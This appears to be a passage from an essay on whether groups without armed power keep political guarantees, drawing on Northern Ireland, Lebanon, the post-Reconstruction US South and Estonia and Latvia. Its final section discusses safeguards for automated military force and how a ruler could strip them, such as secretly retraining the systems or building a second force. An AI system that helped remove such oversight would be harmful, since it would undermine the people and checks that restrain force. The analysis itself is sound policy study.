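Northern Ireland's power-sharing government has often stopped working. Before the IRA disarmed, the British government suspended it for three months in 2000, for a day on two occasions in 2001, and again from 2002. Sinn Féin brought it down in January 2017 by withdrawing its deputy first minister after a scandal over energy subsidies, and it stayed down for three years. The Democratic Unionists did the same in February 2022 in protest at post-Brexit trade rules, and it did not return until February 2024. Northern Ireland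 had no functioning executive for about five of the nearly seventeen years between 2007 and early 2024.

None of these breakdowns let unionists govern alone again, as they had from 1921 to 1972. When the executive falls, civil servants and ministers in London take over. A unionist party that walks out therefore loses its own ministries and gains no control over nationalists. This may have protected nationalists better than the formula for dividing ministries, because the people most tempted to exclude them had nothing to gain by it.

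Nationalists in Northern Ireland also had many votes. People from Catholic backgrounds were 45.7 percent of the population in the 2021 census, slightly more than those from Protestant and other Christian backgrounds, and Sinn Féin had been winning elections for years. The British and Irish governments had written the agreement together and would have objected to majority rule. The effects of these conditions are hard to separate from those of the power-sharing rules, since a much smaller minority without a friendly state next door might never have got the same terms.

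The IRA still posed some threat in 2005. A British government assessment in 2015 found that its leadership structures still existed in much reduced form and that it had access to some weapons, although it was committed to peaceful politics. An armed revival would have been difficult, but a government planning to exclude republicans could not have ruled one out. By the time a revival became very unlikely, a generation of politicians on both sides had built careers inside the institutions.

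### Lebanon: half the seats for about a third of the people

Lebanon's Christians have kept a guaranteed share of power for longer than any other group discussed here, and it is far larger than their share of the population, which most estimates put at about a third. Before the civil war of 1975–90 they held 54 of the 99 seats in parliament, based on a 1932 census, the country's last, that found a slight Christian majority. The Taif Agreement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats, now 64 each. The president is still by custom a Maronite, a member of the country's largest Christian church, but Taif moved much of his power to a cabinet under a Sunni prime minister.

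The military power of Lebanon's Christians collapsed soon after the Taif Agreement. In 1990 the strongest Christian militia, the Lebanese Forces, fought the part of the army under General Michel Aoun, a Christian who had rejected the agreement. That October Syrian troops drove Aoun out of the presidential palace, and he went into exile. The militias gave up their heavy weapons in 1991, except for Hezbollah, the Shia movement fighting Israel's occupation of the south. In 1994 the government banned the Lebanese Forces and arrested their leader, Samir Geagea, who spent eleven years in prison.

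Lebanon's Christians kept the half of parliament's seats that the constitution guaranteed them, but for fifteen years they had little say over who filled those seats. Syria dominated Lebanese politics, and large mixed districts let Muslim voters and Syria's allies choose many of the Christian members. Most Christians boycotted the 1992 election, and one candidate in the Byblos district won a seat with 41 votes. Because Christians had lost their armies, much of their share of power went to politicians acceptable to Damascus.

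Syria withdrew in 2005 after the murder of the former prime minister Rafik Hariri set off huge protests. Aoun came home, Geagea left prison, and both led large parties again. Aoun made an alliance with Hezbollah and became president in 2016, and a new electoral law the next year gave Christian voters more influence over Christian seats. The guarantee had preserved those seats until they became valuable again. If parliament had divided its seats by population in the 1990s, Christians would have had to win back the lost seats from the people holding them.

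Rivalry between Sunnis and Shias helps explain why nobody took the Christians' seats. Dividing the 128 seats by population would leave Christians with about 21 fewer. Sunnis and Shias, who have 27 seats each, would have to agree on who got the extra ones, probably after a new census, and neither could be sure the results would favor it. Both would rather compete for Christian allies, who can decide which bloc has a majority. Every community's share also rests on the same kind of guarantee, so a party that attacked the Christian quota would invite others to attack its own community's quota.

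The positions Christians still held in the state probably helped too. The army's commander is by custom a Maronite, and a large share of its officers are Christian. Any government that used the army against Christians as a community would have risked splitting it, a protection that automated forces would remove.

Weapons still affected who held power in practice. In May 2008 the cabinet tried to shut down Hezbollah's private telephone network, and Hezbollah's fighters took over much of west Beirut. The settlement that followed gave Hezbollah's alliance 11 of the 30 cabinet posts, enough to block major decisions. The alliance gained no seats in parliament and the formal quotas held, but Hezbollah's use of force had won it a veto that the quotas did not provide.

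### Comparing the outcomes

| Group | Main promise | Loss of threat capability | Power afterwards | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lankan Tamils | Provincial councils and further self-rule | May 2009, by defeat | A weak northern council from 2013 to 2018 | Neglect of all provinces; Indian pressure for the 2013 election |
| Former FARC | Ten seats for two terms | By 2017, by agreement | Ten seats until 2026, then none | The agreed end date; very few votes |
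| Syrian Kurds | Rights by decree; army brigades and posts | January to August 2026, mostly by defeat | Some local posts and army units | Fear of insurgency; American mediation |
| Northern Irish republicans | A shared government | 2005, by agreement | A larger share, with long interruptions | Many votes; British and Irish backing |
| Lebanese Christians | Half the seats and the presidency | 1990–91, by defeat and disarmament | The same posts, with little influence until 2005 | Sunni–Shia rivalry; Christian officers |

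How a group lost its weapons does not seem to have determined how much political power it kept. Lebanon's Christians were defeated but kept half the seats in parliament, while the former FARC disarmed under a detailed accord and ended up with no seats in Congress. The results fit better with whether a group's votes could decide who governed. Those of Northern Irish nationalists and Lebanese Christians could, those of Tamils could in one close election, and those of Comunes, the former FARC's party, never could. Electoral colleges and the president chose the members of Syria's first parliament after Assad, so Kurdish votes could not affect the outcome.

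With only five cases, that pattern is easy to find in hindsight, and other differences would explain the outcomes almost as well. The two groups that kept the most also had the most durable guarantees, and foreign governments cared about both settlements. The cases also cover very different lengths of time. Lebanon's bargain has lasted more than thirty years since the militias disarmed, while Syria's was less than a year old in late 2026. An observer in Beirut in 1995 might have concluded that Christians had lost for good.

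These are also well-known cases in which the rulers had made an explicit promise, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such promises survive. None of the five groups was completely helpless. All lived under governments that relied on human soldiers and officials, and most had relatives, voters or allies whose cooperation someone needed. The selection leaves out groups that had no political life left to study, such as the Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh. After Azerbaijan defeated them in September 2023, more than 100,000 people, almost the whole population, fled within about a week.

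## Whether courts and outside powers can protect people who cannot fight

In February 2023, seven months before the Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh fled, the International Court of Justice ordered Azerbaijan to let people and goods move freely along the only road between the region and Armenia. Azerbaijan kept the road mostly closed, and the court had no police to enforce its order. The Russian peacekeepers stationed there did not reopen the road.

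Courts and foreign governments sometimes protect people who have no army. Officials may comply because they think they ought to obey a ruling or keep an international promise, or only because someone with soldiers or money will punish them if they refuse. As with parliaments that restrain rulers, it is hard to tell which is true while the threat lasts. The best evidence comes from places where the rule remained after enforcement ended, such as the American South after 1877, and Estonia and Latvia after they joined the European Union in 2004.

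### The American South after the troops left

After the Civil War ended slavery, Congress made the defeated Southern states let Black men vote, and the Army registered these new voters. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Between 1868 and 1878 Southern voters elected more than a thousand Black men to state legislatures and constitutional conventions.

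During Reconstruction, Black candidates' success depended partly on where soldiers were stationed. Broadstreet's *Sustaining Democracy with Force* describes research by Chacón, Jensen and Yntiso, who found that Black candidates were more likely to win legislative seats where the Army had a post nearby. Congress was shrinking the whole occupation, from about 200 posts in 1871 to 70 by 1876, so many posts closed for reasons that had little to do with local politics. That makes it less likely that the Army had simply chosen places where Black candidates would have won anyway. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) also found that Black people made more social and economic progress where federal enforcement had been stronger.

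The courts weakened this protection before the soldiers left. In 1873 a white force killed scores of Black men at Colfax, Louisiana, after a disputed election. Federal prosecutors won three convictions, but the Supreme Court threw them out in 1876. The next year President Rutherford Hayes ordered the troops guarding the last Republican state governments in the South back to their barracks, and those governments soon fell.

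Black men did not lose the vote as soon as the troops withdrew. Nineteen years later, in 1896, Louisiana still had more than 130,000 registered Black voters. This suggests that a right can outlast the force behind it for some time, although white Democrats were already using violence and fraud to control election results. Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2025) describe disenfranchisement as a two-stage process in which legal changes were only one part.

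Southern politicians also had to consider that the federal government might intervene again. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, but it failed in the Senate. Mississippi adopted a new constitution that year with a literacy test and a poll tax. Fewer than 9,000 of its 147,000 Black residents of voting age were registered to vote afterwards, according to *One Vote Less*, from CHNM, a history centre at George Mason University. In 1894 Congress repealed most of the remaining laws that protected Black voters, and other states followed Mississippi. The threat of federal action had given Black voters some protection even when nobody was carrying it out, but it stopped doing so once Congress had shown it would not act.

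Louisiana removed most Black voters from its rolls before it changed its constitution. New registration laws cut the number of registered Black voters from 130,344 in 1897 to 12,902 in 1898, according to the history magazine 64 Parishes. The same laws cut white registration from 164,088 to 74,133. The state then asked the remaining voters whether to hold a constitutional convention. The convention exempted men from the new voting tests if they, their fathers or their grandfathers had been able to vote before 1867, which let many poor white men back in. By 1904 Louisiana had 1,342 registered Black voters, about 1 percent of the 1897 number.

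The Fifteenth Amendment was still in force in 1903, when Jackson Giles, a Black resident of Alabama, asked the Supreme Court to order officials to register him and thousands of others to vote. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that a court order adding names to a list would achieve nothing if white Alabamians were determined to keep Black people from voting. He told Giles to seek help from the state or from Congress. Economic leverage did not protect Black Southerners either, although the region's farms depended on their work.

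### Why the vote came back

Black Southerners recovered the vote mainly through the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The Act suspended literacy tests in the worst areas and provided for federal registrars, with marshals to protect voters, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. States and counties with a record of discrimination also had to get federal approval before changing their election rules. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults who were registered rose from about 7 percent in 1964 to about 60 percent in 1967.

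Foreign policy gave Washington one reason to act against segregation. The legal historian Mary Dudziak, in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988), argues that racial discrimination damaged the United States in its contest with the Soviet Union. The Justice Department made this argument to the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Court ruled against segregated schools. But Dudziak points out that the ruling improved the country's image abroad whether or not any schools desegregated.

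In 1957 President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could attend a white high school. *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs* (Dudziak 1997) concludes that formal equality was enough to satisfy the Cold War motive there too. Ten years after *Brown*, only about 1 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. The Cold War therefore helps explain why the federal government sided with Black citizens in court, but not why it later sent registrars to Mississippi. Segregationists also used the Cold War, by calling civil rights groups communist.

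Migration changed who needed Black votes. PBS News' *Georgia election fight* describes how Black Southerners moved north and west, shifted towards the Democrats during the New Deal and began electing Black members of Congress from northern cities. A man whom Louisiana kept from voting in New Orleans could move to Chicago and vote there. In 1948 President Truman carried Illinois, Ohio and California by less than one percentage point each, so both parties had reason to court these voters. The logic is the same as in women's suffrage, except that these voters already had the vote and were using it on behalf of relatives who did not. An excluded group can do this only if its members can move somewhere that lets them vote and has some authority over the place they left.

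Party competition explains the timing less well than protest does, since Lyndon Johnson had just won the 1964 election by a landslide. On 7 March 1965 Alabama state troopers beat people marching from Selma for the right to vote, and television stations showed the attack across the country. Johnson sent his voting rights bill to Congress ten days later. The marchers could not have forced Alabama to register them, but northern voters who saw the footage could pressure Congress.

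Boycotts had a more local effect. Most bus passengers in Montgomery, Alabama, were Black, and for over a year from December 1955 they refused to ride. The bus company lost a lot of money, but the city desegregated its buses only after the Supreme Court ruled against it. Black workers' leverage over Southern planters was shrinking, because machines picked most of the cotton by the mid-1960s, when Black Southerners regained the vote. They had lost it when planters most needed their labor. Economic leverage may still have mattered in the cities, where shops and bus companies depended on Black customers.

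Court rulings had some effect before 1965, but local officials kept finding ways around them. After the Supreme Court ended whites-only primaries in 1944, registration among Black adults in the South rose from a few percent to nearly 30 percent by 1960. Louisiana's "understanding clause", however, let registrars decide whether an applicant had interpreted a passage of the constitution correctly. Keele, Cubbison and White (2021) found in *Suppressing Black Votes* that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in the parishes that used the clause, with little effect on white registration. In 1963 a federal court, in an opinion by Judge Wisdom, held the test unconstitutional because of its purpose and discriminatory effect. By then it had kept people off the rolls for years, and a state that lost one case could write another test.

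All these pressures worked through a federal government that had more soldiers and money than any Southern state. The money mattered a great deal in desegregating schools. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed Washington to withhold funds from segregated districts, and Congress greatly increased those funds the next year. By 1968 about a third of Black children in the former Confederacy were in school with white children, up from 1 percent four years earlier. The courts had ruled against school segregation in 1954, but districts began to comply in large numbers only when they stood to lose substantial federal funding.

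The belief that Black people were entitled to vote also helped decide how the federal government used its force. Black Southerners could not have compelled Washington to act, and many of the white voters who wanted it to act had nothing to gain. In 1877 and again in 1890, too few people with power had held that belief strongly enough to make sacrifices to enforce Black voting rights.

Federal protection has since weakened again. In 2013 the Supreme Court ended the requirement for advance approval of election rules. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, it struck down a congressional map that had made two of Louisiana's six districts majority-Black, up from one. Russell (2026) explains in *How a Supreme Court Voting Rights Ruling Echoes the End of Reconstruction* that the ruling makes it much harder to challenge district boundaries as racially discriminatory. A month later the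 state's legislature passed a map that eliminated a majority-Black district, according to PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026).

The historian Gregory Downs told Russell that the South will very likely lose a significant number of its Black members of Congress. The South had none between 1901 and 1973. An election law expert cited by Schoenherr (2026) in *WashU Expert* thinks the November midterm results may have softened the ruling's immediate effect but not its long-term consequences.

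Louisiana's Black citizens can still vote, which makes their position very different from that of their great-grandparents in 1904. But a legislature can weaken a group's votes by moving district boundaries, which would provoke far less resistance than taking the vote from hundreds of thousands of people. A court that once protected the group may allow the new boundaries.

### Membership conditions in Estonia and Latvia

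Russian speakers in Estonia and Latvia had to rely on international organisations, which, unlike the national government in the American South, could not send anyone to register voters. Many of these Russian speakers, or their parents, had arrived under Soviet rule. When Latvia regained independence in 1991, it restored citizenship only to people who had held it before 1940 and to their descendants. That left about 700,000 of its 2.6 million people without Latvian citizenship. In Estonia, up to 400,000 people were left without citizenship of that country.

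Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, studied how European organisations tried to improve the treatment of minorities in Slovakia and Romania during the 1990s. They used letters, visits, advice and public criticism. Sometimes the European Union or the Council of Europe, a human rights body, also made membership conditional on a change in the law. Kelley divided the record into 64 cases, each covering one government's handling of one issue, and interviewed 76 people who had taken part or knew the events well.

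Persuasion alone produced a law that met international standards in 8 percent of cases. When the organisations added a membership condition, this rose to almost three-quarters. The difference was greatest where domestic politicians strongly opposed the change. In those cases, the estimated chance of success in Kelley's model was 3 percent with persuasion alone and 57 percent when a condition was added.

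The organisations chose where to set conditions and may have picked places where they expected to succeed. But they were generally more active where opposition was strong, which should have made their efforts look less effective. They also always combined conditions with persuasion, and Kelley thinks their advice often shaped what the new laws contained. She mainly measured what parliaments passed, which may differ from how officials treated people.

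The timing of particular laws helps show what changed politicians' minds. In 1994 Latvia's parliament considered a quota that would have let about 2,000 people a year become citizens. At that rate, naturalising everyone who lacked citizenship would have taken 350 years. The Council of Europe told a Latvian delegation that the country could not join if it had such a law. Parliament passed the quota anyway in June, but the prime minister asked the president to send it back, and in July parliament replaced it with a timetable for applications.

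For years Estonia ignored advice about its stateless children. In July 1997 the European Commission raised the matter in its report on Estonia's bid for membership, and that December, days before a summit about which countries could start membership talks, the government took up an amendment. Parliament passed it a year later, after another critical report. Politicians in both countries said openly that they were doing this to join the European Union.

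A promise made to gain membership creates a commitment problem, because the government has less reason to keep it once the country has joined. Suppose restricting a minority's rights is worth 190 units to a government and membership is worth 300. The government will protect the minority in order to join. If breaking the promise later would lose it only 50 units through foreign criticism and reduced funding, it will then restrict those rights, unless doing so would also lose it at least 140 units at home. Membership conditions can therefore give lasting protection only if the years before accession create citizens, voters or habits that are hard to remove.

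Kelley had found no reversals by the time she wrote, but she warned that this was weak evidence of a change in beliefs, because the countries were still about to join. Their record since accession has been mixed. Estonia began giving citizenship automatically to newborn children of stateless residents in 2016, and Latvia followed in 2020, although both no longer had to qualify for membership. Both governments have also been phasing out teaching in Russian in state schools. The citizenship right they extended affected few people and encouraged children to grow up as Estonians or Latvians, while the Russian-language schooling they restricted helped Russian speakers remain a separate community.

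Estonia has also taken away a political right. Its 1992 constitution let all permanent residents vote in local elections, whatever their citizenship. On 26 March 2025 parliament voted by 93 to 7 to limit this right to citizens of Estonia and other EU countries. The main target was Russian and Belarusian citizens, who could not vote in that October's elections, while stateless residents could vote one last time. *Estonia bans non-EU citizens from voting in local elections* (Szymanowski, 2025) reports that nearly 72,000 people, mostly Russian speakers, lost the right to vote.

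The change went further than its sponsors had first proposed. International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental body that studies democracy, reports that a November 2024 draft would have guaranteed stateless people the local vote, and that only about a third of Estonia's 83,500 Russian citizens had previously taken part in local elections. The Baltic Times' *Estonian president promulgates constitutional amendment* (2025) reports that President Alar Karis signed the amendment but complained that parliament had not properly analysed its effects.

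The council of Kohtla-Järve, a mainly Russian-speaking town, asked the Supreme Court to strike the amendment down because nearly half of the town's residents would lose the vote. The court refused. ERR News' *Top court* reports that the court reasoned that parliament had followed the correct procedure and that international law does not require Estonia to let non-citizens vote. The procedure required a four-fifths majority, but a high threshold protects a minority only if enough members of parliament want to defend it, and very few did.

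Rait Maruste, a former chief justice, defends the amendment in Verfassungsblog's *Narrowing the Estonian Electorate* (2025). He argues that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia could not let citizens of an aggressor state help run its towns, which control much of education policy and have a say in choosing the president. He adds that these residents can apply for Estonian citizenship. One objection is that many of them have lived in Estonia for decades and have no influence over what Russia does.

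No outside body had made the local vote a condition of membership, so its removal does not show that a European condition failed. The citizenship reforms that Europe demanded have survived, and citizens can vote in national elections. By 2021 about 60 percent of Estonia's Russian-speaking residents were citizens. On this evidence, a minority should ask outsiders to help it gain citizenship, because a later parliament would find that harder to cancel than a privilege for foreigners.

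These Russian speakers had no armed force of their own, but it is difficult to treat them as powerless because Russia, which had a very large army, claimed to speak for them. Kelley argues that Russia's support did not win them concessions. The laws were harshest in the early 1990s, when Russia had more than 100,000 military personnel in the Baltic states, and its threats mostly caused resentment. However, she accepts that Russia helped bring the issue before European organisations, which were interested partly because they wanted to prevent a conflict.

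In 2025 the threat from the same army was the main argument for taking a right away. Russian speakers in Narva suffered some of the consequences of that threat, though they could no more restrain Moscow than Comunes could restrain Colombia's dissidents. India's pressure on Sri Lanka and American pressure in Syria also depended on the interests of foreign governments that the minorities could not control.

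### Guarantees that would survive automated force

In all these cases, people had to enforce the rules, whether as soldiers, registrars or officials who could refuse a country membership. If machines replaced most soldiers and police, designers could build some limits into the machines. Forethought proposes several such limits to prevent coups. An excluded group would need to know who could remove these limits and how difficult or risky that would be.

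One proposal is for military AI systems to obey the law and refuse unlawful orders. This might stop a president from using them to close parliament, but it would do much less for a group that the government excludes by legal means. Louisiana's legislature passed the state's registration laws, and Estonia's amendment passed with 93 votes, so systems that followed the law would have enforced both. They might have refused in Louisiana if their designers had programmed them to put the Fifteenth Amendment above state law, but the Supreme Court was upholding such laws at the time.

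Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that a government would still need human soldiers to put down a revolt, and those soldiers could refuse. A government could get around this rule by taking away a group's citizenship, as Syria did to many Kurds in 1962. The rule also would not have covered the 700,000 people whom Latvia left without citizenship in 1991. A rule that protected all residents would be safer.

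Whoever controls the training of these systems could remove either limit. A ministry that owns the only copy and can retrain it in secret could do so with almost no difficulty. This is harder if independent auditors regularly test the systems and can report their findings to parliament and the public. But the auditors only reveal the change, and someone else has to be able to act on it.

Dividing control would give more people that ability. Forethought describes one arrangement in which different officers control separate groups of weapons, and another in which a large force can act only after several people approve. A court could also have the power to veto orders. Governments could buy from several companies, so that a hidden fault or loyalty in one company's systems would not affect the whole army.

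Suppose five people hold keys and three must approve an order to attack an excluded group. If each has a 30 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the order goes through about 16 percent of the time. If the president can appoint two people who always agree, it goes through about 66 percent of the time. If all five belong to a majority that hates the group, dividing control makes hardly any difference. Protection therefore depends mostly on who appoints the keyholders. A group would be safest if it chose one of them and that person could veto the domestic use of force.

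A ruler would find such a veto easier to accept than a rival as minister of defence, because a keyholder who can only block an order cannot stage a coup. But a veto over force cannot make a government act, so it would not have made Sri Lanka hold provincial elections.

The ruler might also build a second force outside the system. That would be expensive and hard to hide if he needed chips, software and maintenance from companies that could cut him off, but cheap if he controlled the whole supply chain. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but thinks he could not remove some of them alone, such as limits that a supplier enforces technically or oversight by another branch of government. Those safeguards would protect an excluded group only as long as the supplier or the other branch was willing to defend it.

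A third proposal is to give people a stake in AI companies or in a national fund before their work loses its value. Dividends would replace some of their wages, and shares could carry votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could stay wealthy this way but lose influence over the economy, because AI systems would make more of the decisions. They also point out that even states that relied on their people have seized property.

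Groups without an army have sometimes kept what they own. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives, which were delaying an oil pipeline, by granting 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to corporations they owned. The law restricted the sale of shares, so poor shareholders could not sell them to outsiders, and the corporations still exist. By contrast, Uganda's Asians owned much of the country's business in 1972, when Idi Amin expelled most of them and gave their property to his supporters. He was willing to accept the severe damage this did to the economy.

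A parliament could cancel an excluded group's stake by law, and a company could make it worthless by issuing new shares or moving its profits elsewhere. The risk of doing so would depend on who else owned the same kind of shares. The government could take a stake held in a separate fund without harming anyone else, but if the group held ordinary shares alongside pension funds, foreign investors and the ruler's own supporters, a seizure would alarm all of them. Amin's supporters gained from his seizures, so a group would do better to share ownership with people who could make trouble for the government than to own things alone.
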